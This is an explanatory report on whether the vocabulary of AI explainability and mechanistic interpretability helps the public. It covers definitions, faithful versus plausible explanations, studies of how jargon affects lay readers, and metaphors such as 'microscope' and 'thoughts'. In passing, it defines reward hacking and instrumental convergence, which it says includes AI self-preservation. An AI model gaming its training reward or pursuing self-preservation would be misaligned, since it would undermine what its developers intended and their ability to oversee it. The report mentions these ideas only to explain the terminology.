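# Explainability and mechanistic interpretability: do the words and methods of AI transparency help the public understand AI?

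## The terms and the basics of a neural network

Explainability and mechanistic interpretability are two lines of research into why an AI system behaves as it does. Explainability research, known as explainable AI, aims to give reasons for a system's output that its users, or the people its decisions affect, can follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts inside a trained neural network cause its behaviour and how they do it, and its findings are written mostly for other researchers. Both are forms of transparency, which also includes disclosure, such as a company publishing a list of the data it used.

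Explainability and mechanistic interpretability are needed because engineers write only the training procedure for a modern AI system, and that procedure produces the rules the system follows. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This research may not help people outside the field understand the resulting system, and one early obstacle is that researchers disagree about what their main terms mean.

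### How a language model produces a word

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly predicts what comes next in a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. In "The capital of Texas is", each word is one token, but a rare word would break into several. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. Any such list, at any point in the computation, is called an activation.

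The activations pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using other numbers called weights (or parameters), and passes a new list for each token to the layer above. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two steps. The attention step adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, so the list for "is" can include information from "capital" and "Texas". The other step processes each position separately. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with each prompt.

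After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Dallas" and "the", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again. An answer of three hundred words takes several hundred runs.

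Anyone who has the weights can inspect every step of this computation. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token at each layer, so the five tokens of the Texas prompt produce 12 × 5 × 768 = 46,080 numbers, counting only the lists that pass from layer to layer. For GPT-3, released a year later, the total is about 5.9 million. None of these numbers is labelled, and even a complete record of them doesn't explain why the model favoured "Austin". The model may hold something like a table of states and capitals, or it may favour "Austin" because the word often appears near "Texas" and "capital" in the training text. A model that relied on how often words appear together might also name Chicago as the capital of Illinois. An explanation should distinguish between these two cases, which the unlabelled numbers alone do not do.

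Reading the numbers one at a time does not explain much either. A single neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer, often responds to several unrelated things, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) count among the major obstacles in their paper *Unboxing the Black Box*. A draft specification on explainability from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes the more general point that access is not enough, because a structure of millions of parameters does not usually represent a decision process in an intelligible way. The draft also distinguishes two kinds of "black box": a closed system, whose owner lets outsiders see only the outputs, and an opaque one, which nobody can readily follow even with full access. Publishing the weights gives outsiders access to a system but does not make it less opaque.

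### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

Several bodies have tried to define the terms. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) is a briefing for policymakers from Britain's national academy of sciences. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers to organisations that build or use AI. The table lists their definitions alongside those from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the specification ISO/IEC published in September 2025, and *Position* (2026), by the machine-learning researchers Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues.

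| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| The Royal Society | "a wider range of users can understand why or how a conclusion was reached" | "some sense of understanding how the technology works" |
| NIST | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation"; answers "how" | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes"; answers "why" |
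| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | understanding a system's outputs; answers "why" | understanding its internal workings; answers "how" |
| ISO/IEC | a given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | no separate property; "explainability" serves as the umbrella term |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | methods that probe a model after someone has built it | a property of models simple enough to follow by design |

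Kowalska and Kwaśnicka match "how" and "why" to explainability and interpretability in exactly the opposite way to NIST. The Royal Society's briefing nearly reverses NIST's definitions as well, but it separates the words mainly by audience, and its explainability may answer either question. The briefing doesn't keep strictly to its own distinction either, since it makes "the case for explainable AI" under a heading about why interpretability matters. The Royal Society has since archived the briefing, with a warning that it may not reflect the Society's current position. NIST is also revising its framework.

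The disagreement over definitions has practical consequences. If a city council asked for an "interpretable" system to rank housing applications, suppliers could do three different things and each claim to have met the request. A supplier who follows NIST could state plainly what each ranking means for the applicant. One who follows Kowalska and Kwaśnicka could explain the model's internals, and one who follows Moshkovitz and colleagues would have to replace the model with a simpler one.

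Attempts to standardize the terms have tended to produce more definitions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) adopts formal definitions "to eliminate ambiguities", but it assigns "how" to interpretability and "why" to explainability, which contradicts NIST. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, treats the two terms as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish the terms while others use them interchangeably, and attributes the differences to the intuitions of each discipline rather than to any shared theory.

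In *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* (2026), Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis systematically reviewed published definitions of the two terms. They broke each definition into units of meaning and sorted the units under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. The two concepts overlapped, and definitions of each varied in how formal they were and how much they depended on a particular user or setting. In interviews with people who work in the area for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), however, ten of fifteen took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and interviewees saw explainability as the broader term.

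Few researchers state precisely in their papers what an explanation should achieve. If they all did, the loose labels might be tolerable. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. The 11% figure is approximate, since the model's answers matched a human reader's on 88% of a sample of 25, but an error of that size would not account for the difference between the two percentages.

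The term "transparency" causes less confusion. The Royal Society associates it with some access to the data or the algorithm, NIST with the information available to people who interact with a system, and ISO/IEC with communicating appropriate information to stakeholders. All three concern what people can find out. NIST also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

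### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use, two technical and two cultural. An example helps to compare them. Suppose researchers show that they can use a simple statistical test on a model's activations to determine whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but they never check whether the model uses that information. Is that mechanistic interpretability?

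The study is not mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, which requires a causal account of how a model's internal states turn input into output. It does qualify in the broad technical sense, which covers any research that describes a model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, the label belongs to work from one particular community, so whether the study qualifies depends on who the researchers are. It qualifies in the broad cultural sense, which covers the whole field of AI interpretability, especially work on language models. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

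The technical term "mechanistic interpretability" also came to mark a social group. From about 2016, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying what neural networks had learned about grammar. They had a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018 and their own track at the field's main conference by 2020. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an output, and doubts about such maps were growing. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his own approach from saliency maps. He and his colleagues wanted to trace how neurons combine into working parts, which they called circuits, and they published the results as a series of online articles between March 2020 and April 2021.

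Some of that group moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they defined their work by analogy with reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read. Language researchers had already been working in this area for years. The newcomers often came from outside the field, many drawn by the argument that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers. Neither group read much of the other's work. When the newcomers began to submit to academic conferences, the older community publicly complained that they were reinventing known tools. By then, technique was already an unreliable way to tell which work counted as mechanistic. One example is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.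 Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field counted the technique as mechanistic but left out the paper that Nanda credited with it.

Then the label began to attract students and grants, and the older community adopted it too. Saphra and Wiegreffe were participants who had published earlier papers on the language side. Their irritation shows now and then, but the chronology does not depend on it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who draw on their paper, give much the same account.

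The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since settled as a label, but its definition remains loose. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describe scattered research communities converging under the term. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, drew more than 600 people. It invited any paper that uses a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" even of that criterion. For the next workshop, in 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the subject as "the study of how neural networks function". The broad technical meaning now mostly prevails. The old aim of a complete account is now called "ambitious" interpretability, in contrast to "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for whatever helps with a practical task. Barez and colleagues still describe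 the field's scope and standards as evolving.

The rest of this report uses each term in one sense. Explainability means giving reasons for an AI system's output that its users or the people affected can follow. Mechanistic interpretability means the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network cause its behaviour, and how. This definition keeps the narrow technical meaning's focus on causes but applies regardless of who did the research. NIST's framework links explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why", and the definitions here reverse that. Transparency is the umbrella term for disclosing facts about a system and making its working understandable. "Feature" is used as in mechanistic interpretability, to mean a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with something recognisable, such as a mention of Texas. In explainable AI, the word usually means an input,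 such as an applicant's age.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications, and it rejects a woman with the explanation "The role calls for five years' experience and the applicant has three." A recruiter would find this reasonable, and the applicant might too. But suppose the model still rejects her when someone changes her CV to show six years' experience, and accepts her when they restore the three years and change only her postcode. In that case, the model rejected her because of her postcode, which the explanation didn't mention.

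That explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. Neither guarantees the other, and an unfaithful explanation is hard for readers to spot. Everything in the recruiter's sentence was true of the CV, and it took an experiment on the model to show that the sentence gave a false account of the decision. The Royal Society warned in 2019 that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead people about how well a system works.

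Researchers have argued over whether an explanation must be faithful to count as one, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, and the ISO/IEC draft does not require it. The draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which identifies grounds sufficient for the decision whether or not they played any part in it. Either counts as an explanation if it is put into a form that people can understand. By that standard, the sentence about the five years could count as an explanation if the experience gap were reason enough to reject her. That may be enough for an employer who only wants to know whether a rejection was defensible, but it is not enough for an applicant who suspects discrimination.

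Faithfulness alone is not enough either. The 46,080 numbers that GPT-2 produces on the Texas prompt are a faithful record, but they are useless to nearly everyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases, but note that a correct explanation can also be too coarse to give any insight. Of the 617 papers they examined, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with human users. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, and nearly a quarter said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it from their expectations.

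### Who is asking

How much detail is enough depends on who wants the explanation and what for. In the case of the hiring model, at least five kinds of people might ask for one:

- A researcher wants to know which internal parts produced the rejection, and whether the same parts are at work on other CVs.
- An auditor or regulator wants to know what data the system used and whether, over thousands of cases, it treats some groups worse than others.
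- The recruiter, a professional user, wants to know how far to rely on this recommendation and when the system tends to go wrong.
- The applicant wants to know what counted against her, and what she could contest or change.
- A member of the general public, who may never apply for the job, wants to know whether employers should use such systems at all and who answers for their mistakes.

The Royal Society and ISO/IEC describe the needs of the first four in similar terms. The Royal Society adds that a person facing a single decision is usually helped most by an explanation of that decision, while a developer may need an explanation of the whole system. People also tend to ask contrastive questions. The applicant wants to know why she was turned down when someone else was not, and a full list of causes would not help her much.

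The general public appears less often in these documents. The ISO/IEC specification groups the parties whose objectives matter under ten headings, from data providers to regulators. One heading covers people subject to a system's decisions, but none covers the public at large. End users are a closer audience than the public, yet in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of practitioners named the difficulty of explaining results to them, which tied for the most common complaint.

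There is some evidence of what ordinary people want. In 2018 a British patient-safety research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned citizens' juries on four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting CVs, matching kidney donors with recipients, and choosing offenders for rehabilitation programmes. The jurors had to weigh explanations against accuracy. The Royal Society reports that they gave explanations a high priority in some settings and put accuracy first in others. Explanations mattered more to them when someone would need one to challenge a decision or learn what to do differently next time.

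## Why interpretability research is hard to explain to the public

People who want to challenge a decision need an explanation they can follow, but research on the insides of neural networks rarely offers one. In *Public engagement with AI*, Brigitte Nerlich (2025), who writes about science and language for a University of Nottingham blog, put much of the blame on mathematics. While listening to a webinar whose speakers wanted AI researchers to hear more voices from outside their field, she thought that outsiders might also listen to the researchers. She already followed some on social media but mostly couldn't understand them.

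### The mathematics

Nerlich argues that many of the most important insights into how AI behaves arise in abstract mathematical spaces that lay people can hardly picture. The tools that make the research possible therefore make it "nearly impossible to communicate beyond the actual experts". In her view, outsiders lack the technical details and, more fundamentally, cannot engage with the problems as researchers meet them every day. She suspects that this is one reason why public discussion of AI tends either to stay very general or to focus on familiar products such as chatbots and driverless cars.

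This is one reader's account, and she credits some of it to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but anyone can check her examples. One is "projecting activations onto interpretable directions", which is routine in mechanistic interpretability. A direction is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that researchers have matched with something recognisable, such as a mention of Texas. To project an activation onto it, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results: $s = \sum_i a_i d_i$. With three numbers instead of GPT-2's 768, an activation of (2, 1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a score of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A high score suggests that the activation contains information about Texas.

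Anyone who can multiply can follow that calculation, so "nearly impossible" is too strong for the arithmetic. It better describes explaining why a direction should correspond to Texas at all, how researchers found it, and whether the model uses it. Each answer relies on more ideas that are just as unfamiliar, all of which an expert can leave out when talking to a colleague.

### The same words with different meanings

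"Projecting activations" sounds technical, so outsiders know that they don't understand it. Nerlich's other example, "alignment", is more misleading. Lay people may take it to mean making AI systems good or safe in some general sense. Researchers, she says, often have a specific technical problem in mind, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted, or distributional shift, in which a model encounters situations unlike its training data. She thinks neither side is wrong.

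In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values, while in practice researchers measure it by narrow stand-ins, such as how well a model's answers match people's recorded preferences. Developers can benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this ambiguity has predictable effects and that institutions reward it, but they do not claim that speakers set out to deceive.

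Ordinary verbs cause similar trouble. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that researchers have used "predict" for decades without meaning anything about thought. Someone outside the field may reasonably assume that predicting something requires understanding it, and so take the statement that a language model predicts the next word to imply that the model understands. Researchers dispute whether language models understand anything.

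Researchers themselves use "alignment" in more than one sense, so Nerlich's contrast between one public meaning and one expert meaning is too simple. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings among researchers: that a system reliably does what people ask of it, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that a very capable future system does not pursue aims of its own against human interests. The second is fairly close to how Nerlich's lay reader understands the word. The three aims can also conflict in practice. Reducing a model's false statements serves the first, but some researchers who worry about the third may object, because it also makes the model more competent. Anyone explaining "alignment" to the public therefore needs to know which meaning the researchers in question intend.

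Some experts barely know these terms. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. A third had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Older technical terms were also unfamiliar to many, as 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a standard concept in machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, they suggest that technical vocabulary, including that of AI safety, separates specialists from one another as well as from the public.

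### Research for researchers

Interpretability research may answer questions that lay people do not ask, and plainer words would not fix that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define the field partly by its audience. It aims at scientific understanding that is useful to "researchers and developers, rather than directly targeting end-users or the general public". They say that explaining a model to theorists takes something like the scientific method, in which researchers repeat experiments and revise their theories as the results come in. Barez and colleagues list evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do among the field's aims, and these are also the aims of people who build or check AI systems. The public could benefit from all three without understanding the research, much as airline passengers benefit from studies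 of metal fatigue that they never read.

Interpretability tools are also built for specialists. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing interfaces for inspecting a model's computation are designed for users who already know how the models work, and produce results that are not directly readable. The programming libraries beneath these interfaces require even more knowledge, including how engineers code language models. In response, Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool for beginners and compared it with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts.

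Williams and colleagues also argue that there is no one correct way to divide a neural network into parts, which suggests that the field's present focus is a choice. Biologists study ecosystems, organs or molecules depending on what they want to know, and none of these levels is the true one. The argument is about researchers with different goals, but it extends to other people. An applicant rejected by a hiring model might need a much less detailed account of the model than an engineer would, and that account could still be true.

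Explanations written for the public can still be unclear. In the experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of a medical AI system for the people who would use it or be affected by it. They often used machine learning terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix". Of the explanations of individual results, written for patients, 22% relied on medical terms that few patients would know, such as "neovascularization".

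### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

Nerlich had just finished her post when she came across *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025). She added a postscript wondering how people would judge explanations containing AI jargon. The two psychologists had run nine experiments with 6,698 people. Earlier studies seemed to conflict, with some finding that jargon made explanations more satisfying and others that it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo used their first three experiments to work out when each happens.

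Participants read short explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The first experiment used circular explanations. "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light" only restates what the reader wanted explained. A second version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, and a third replaced some of the plain words with jargon. The second experiment used minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism. The third experiment used complete explanations: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and the energy it discharges can come out as visible light. Participants rated each text from 1 to 7. The table shows the change in average rating compared with the plain version.

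| Explanation | Use of jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | added | +0.68 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Circular | replacing plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | added | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.60 |
| Minimal | replacing plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | added | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.55 |
| Complete | replacing plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

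Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It raised their average rating from about 2.8 to 3.5, which is still below the middle of the scale and well below the 4.4 that plain, complete explanations received. Readers did not find the circular explanations any easier to comprehend with the jargon added.

Cruz and Lombrozo proposed that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and then assume that the jargon fills it. In a further experiment with 1,014 people, participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations when these contained jargon, which accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more like an expert, but this does not seem to explain the rise, because it happened with complete explanations too, and those did not become more satisfying.

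Cruz and Lombrozo also tested invented jargon. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, they replaced "hydrolysis" with the made-up word "dryholysis". Readers were again more satisfied with circular explanations that contained invented words, and saw fewer gaps in them. The same thing happened when the explanations looked like social media posts. Readers cannot have learned any chemistry from "dryholysis", so they must have been responding to how technical the word looked.

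Two simple exercises reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations, though neither removed it entirely. One group tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only from a complete explanation, and the advantage fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. Another group wrote their own explanations, and it fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. People in this second group had also thought they could explain a phenomenon better when they had read about it in jargon, but they lowered that estimate after trying to explain it.

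### The "Austin feature"

Suppose someone says that a language model completed "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" because its Austin feature was active. If researchers gave the feature that name after noticing a pattern in the activations whenever the model is about to say "Austin", the explanation means only that the model said "Austin" because the pattern that appears when it says "Austin" appeared. This is circular in the same way as the sentence about crushed candy, and the technical word "feature" makes the circularity harder to see. It is more obvious in plainer words, such as "It said Austin because the part of it that goes with Austin was active."

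The explanation also leaves out why the Austin feature was active and not one for Dallas, another city in Texas. A fuller explanation would include which parts of the prompt activated the Austin feature and what the model would have answered if researchers had suppressed it. Two researchers could still use the original sentence as shorthand for an experimental result if they had identified the feature separately, from texts about the city, and shown that suppressing it changed the model's answer. A newcomer who heard the same sentence could not tell whether any such experiment had been done.

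Cruz and Lombrozo did not test this sentence or any other text about the inside of an AI model. Their examples came from subjects such as chemistry, health and climate, so we can only infer that "feature" would affect readers as "charged leptons" did. The effect could be weaker, because "feature" is an everyday word and may not strike people as technical. Cruz and Lombrozo also think their results probably depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate, which people who distrust AI companies may not do.

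A study of AI explanations found something similar, although it did not concern jargon. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments. After each attempt, a third of them received a useful explanation from an AI agent, a third received one with no new information, and a third received none. People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. But in a later test without help, those who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, a difference that satisfaction ratings alone would have missed.

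### When jargon puts readers off

Other research on jargon seems at first to contradict Cruz and Lombrozo. For *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 650 adults read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of biological material. About half read versions with jargon. *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (Ohio State News, 2020) describes one that credited a surgical robot's performance to "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said that programming made the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky".

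People who read the version with jargon found it more difficult. They also reported less interest in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Half of them could hover over a difficult term to see a definition, worded exactly as in the plain version, but the definitions made no difference to how hard they found the text. Shulman interprets this to mean that specialised words make people feel the message is not for them, and that a definition comes too late to change this. In a companion paper on the same 650 people, Bullock and colleagues (2019) reported that jargon also made readers more resistant to persuasion, more inclined to see the technologies as risky and less supportive of adopting them.

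The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Shulman's team mostly asked how readers felt about the text, the technology and themselves, while Cruz and Lombrozo asked whether a particular explanation was satisfying. The surgical robot paragraph also had real content, with jargon in place of plain words. When Cruz and Lombrozo made the same kind of change to complete explanations, satisfaction and comprehensibility both fell. Todd Rogers and Shulman (2025) later discussed these findings in *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading*, which describes a choice for scientists between technical language that reflects precision and authority and simpler language that maximizes clarity.

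If Shulman's result applies to interpretability, defining the technical terms would help only a little. A company could define "feature" in every explanation and still lose the readers it hoped to reach. This too is an inference, because although two of Shulman's topics were machines that use AI, the paragraphs described what the machines do and not the computations inside a neural network.

### Is AI a special case?

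Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, so one could argue that every technical field has the same problem. By 2020 Shulman and colleagues had studied about 20 scientific and political topics and found the same pattern in all of them. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), a more recent study from computer security, examined explanations of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip that shield data during processing. It also recommends avoiding jargon. Participants answered more questions correctly when the text stated the answer than when they had to infer it. Better explanations did not always increase trust, and in some cases the information made people slightly more sceptical.

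Nerlich anticipated this reply. She grants that other fields are similar, but AI seems different to her because so much depends on it and there is so little time. If she is right, failing to explain AI does more harm than failing to explain sparking candy, but that doesn't mean AI is harder to explain.

A better reason to think that mechanistic interpretability is harder to explain is that researchers often have no complete account of why a language model gave a particular answer. Some critics doubt that a short account is possible for models this large. The parts of an account that researchers do have, such as directions in a list of 768 numbers, have no everyday counterpart. Cruz and Lombrozo, by contrast, could explain the candy completely in plain words because scientists had already worked out the mechanism, and because it involved things readers know, such as static electricity.

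Experts can also reply that they need their terms. *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (Physics Today, 2020) notes that jargon can help professionals convey ideas more precisely and persuasively, and Shulman agrees that it is appropriate for scientific audiences. Nerlich likewise accepts that the terms she finds baffling mark important distinctions. For example, saying that a feature was active is a weaker claim than saying that it caused the output, and "the model was thinking of Austin" blurs the two. Jargon may even help lay readers. In several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, it made them more inclined to seek an expert's advice before accepting an explanation, which is sensible when they cannot judge the explanation themselves. This is less useful for people who have no expert to ask, such as a rejected job applicant.

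The need for precision justifies jargon in a research paper, but not in an explanation for the public. That justification also depends on the terms being precise, and "feature" may not be. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes use it for a pattern inside the model and sometimes for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reads that a model "has a feature for Austin" may need to know which is meant, and even a specialist can't tell from the word alone.

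## Proposals to change the vocabulary

If even specialists cannot tell which sense of "feature" a colleague means, the field may need different words. Writers on AI have tried ordinary language and familiar metaphors, and researchers have proposed new names for the field and invented words.

### Ordinary words

VandeHei (2026) wrote in *AI 101*, an explainer on the news site Axios, that "the AI language is just plain weird". The explainer puts the terms into plain language one at a time. For example, models that hallucinate "make stuff up", and an agent is an AI that can take action. Definitions like these are enough for someone following the news.

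*AI 101* covers AI in general. *3 suggestions about jargon in EA* offers a more careful version of the idea for technical writing. The post is about effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on AI safety. It advises writers to try making their point without jargon first, and to explain any jargon they keep, or link to an explanation, when they first use it. For example, people often write "existential risk" when they mean only that humanity might die out. "Extinction risk" is easier to understand and more accurate in that case, because "existential risk" also includes other permanent disasters, such as a dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

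Mechanistic interpretability has fewer terms that can easily be replaced with plain words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. It reports that "inhibiting 'Dallas' features decreases the activation of 'Texas' features" but leaves "say a capital" features largely unaffected. A plain version of the first finding might be "When researchers turned down the part of the model that deals with Dallas, the part that deals with Texas became less active too."

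The plain sentence loses a good deal of information. "Part" suggests a component with a fixed place, like a part of an engine, whereas a feature is a pattern in the activations. "Deals with Dallas" presents a label as a fact. The researchers chose the label after reading texts in which the feature was active, and they call some of their labels "very rough interpretations". "Turned down" is too weak, because they set the features to a negative multiple of their original values, which goes further than switching them off. The most serious omission is the "say a capital" features, whose stability was the evidence that the experiment had not simply disrupted everything in the model.

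A longer version can restore most of this: "Researchers found patterns in the model's numbers that tend to appear when a text mentions Dallas. When they reversed these patterns, the patterns for Texas weakened as well, but the patterns that lead the model to name a capital city hardly changed." This version contains no specialised terms but is more than twice as long as the original.

Simpler wording may also fail to explain anything. *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (the title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written at length about the dangers of AI) criticises people who shorten and simplify an argument's wording without adapting its ideas. One example is a poster for the campaign group Pause AI, which said that narrow AI learns chess by playing games, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. All the words were easy,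 but one reader thought the poster made an AGI look like an AI that makes chess AIs. The suggested replacement says that narrow AI does one kind of task and AGI does many. The essay relies on its author's instincts and conversations rather than tests, but the poster is a convincing example.

The longer Dallas sentence has the same fault. It describes each step of the experiment but omits the purpose, which was to find out whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised the answer. Most readers would learn more from "The model seems to have reached Austin partly by way of Texas", although they couldn't judge the evidence from it.

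Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former acting director of the White House science office, goes further in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast conversation with Caroline Green. Nelson says experts explained vaccines "in their language" during the pandemic, as though people would accept a vaccine once they understood how a spike protein works. Many people wanted to know whether something developed so quickly was safe for a child or a grandmother, and a simpler account of spike proteins would not have told them. The same problem would arise if a job applicant asked why a model rejected her and was given a simpler description of the model's features.

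### Thoughts, microscopes and biology

Metaphors are much shorter than careful paraphrases. Anthropic presented its research to the public as *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In the trade press, *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025) repeated the microscope and thought metaphors but put "thinks" in quotation marks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a method for turning activations into text, Anthropic wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts", with no quotation marks around "thoughts". The blog Astral Codex Ten introduces mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind".

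Lindsey and colleagues make a good case for the word "biology". Evolution follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms, and a simple training procedure similarly produces intricate mechanisms inside a model. A newcomer can learn from the word alone that researchers have to observe and experiment, because there is no design to consult.

A metaphor can also lead to an experiment. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the researchers asked whether it was "planning" the rhyme or improvising. They found that features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before the second line began, and that interfering with them strongly affected which word ended the line. The experiment gives "planning" a definite meaning, but only for readers who hear about it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

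Other metaphors overstate what researchers understand or can observe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their comparison of features to cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", because biologists know what a cell is, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. "Microscope" is more misleading, because a biologist using one looks at the cell itself, while these researchers mostly look at a second, more readable model that imperfectly imitates the original. They estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Mind reading" is worse still, because it suggests that the model contains finished sentences that someone could read.

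Critics also complain more broadly that human terms for machines give people false beliefs about the machines. "Hallucination", for example, may suggest that a model perceives things. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) list several consequences that critics fear, from exaggerated worries about jobs to police forces relying on facial recognition. They also point out that critics have largely assumed, without testing it, that the wording changes what people believe.

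Their own experiment used responses from 815 people in the United States, who answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered again. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and each had two versions with the same content but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on people's views about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, or whether AI is good for society.

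Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their opinions changed substantially, so the earlier result was not due to fixed views. This group also began to describe AI in more human terms.

Inie and Druga (2024) reported a similar result in an earlier study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, which showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, describing the products in human terms did not make people more likely to trust them. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product combined with the kind of human term.

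By contrast, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) found an effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. They replicated the result in a second study with 604 people.

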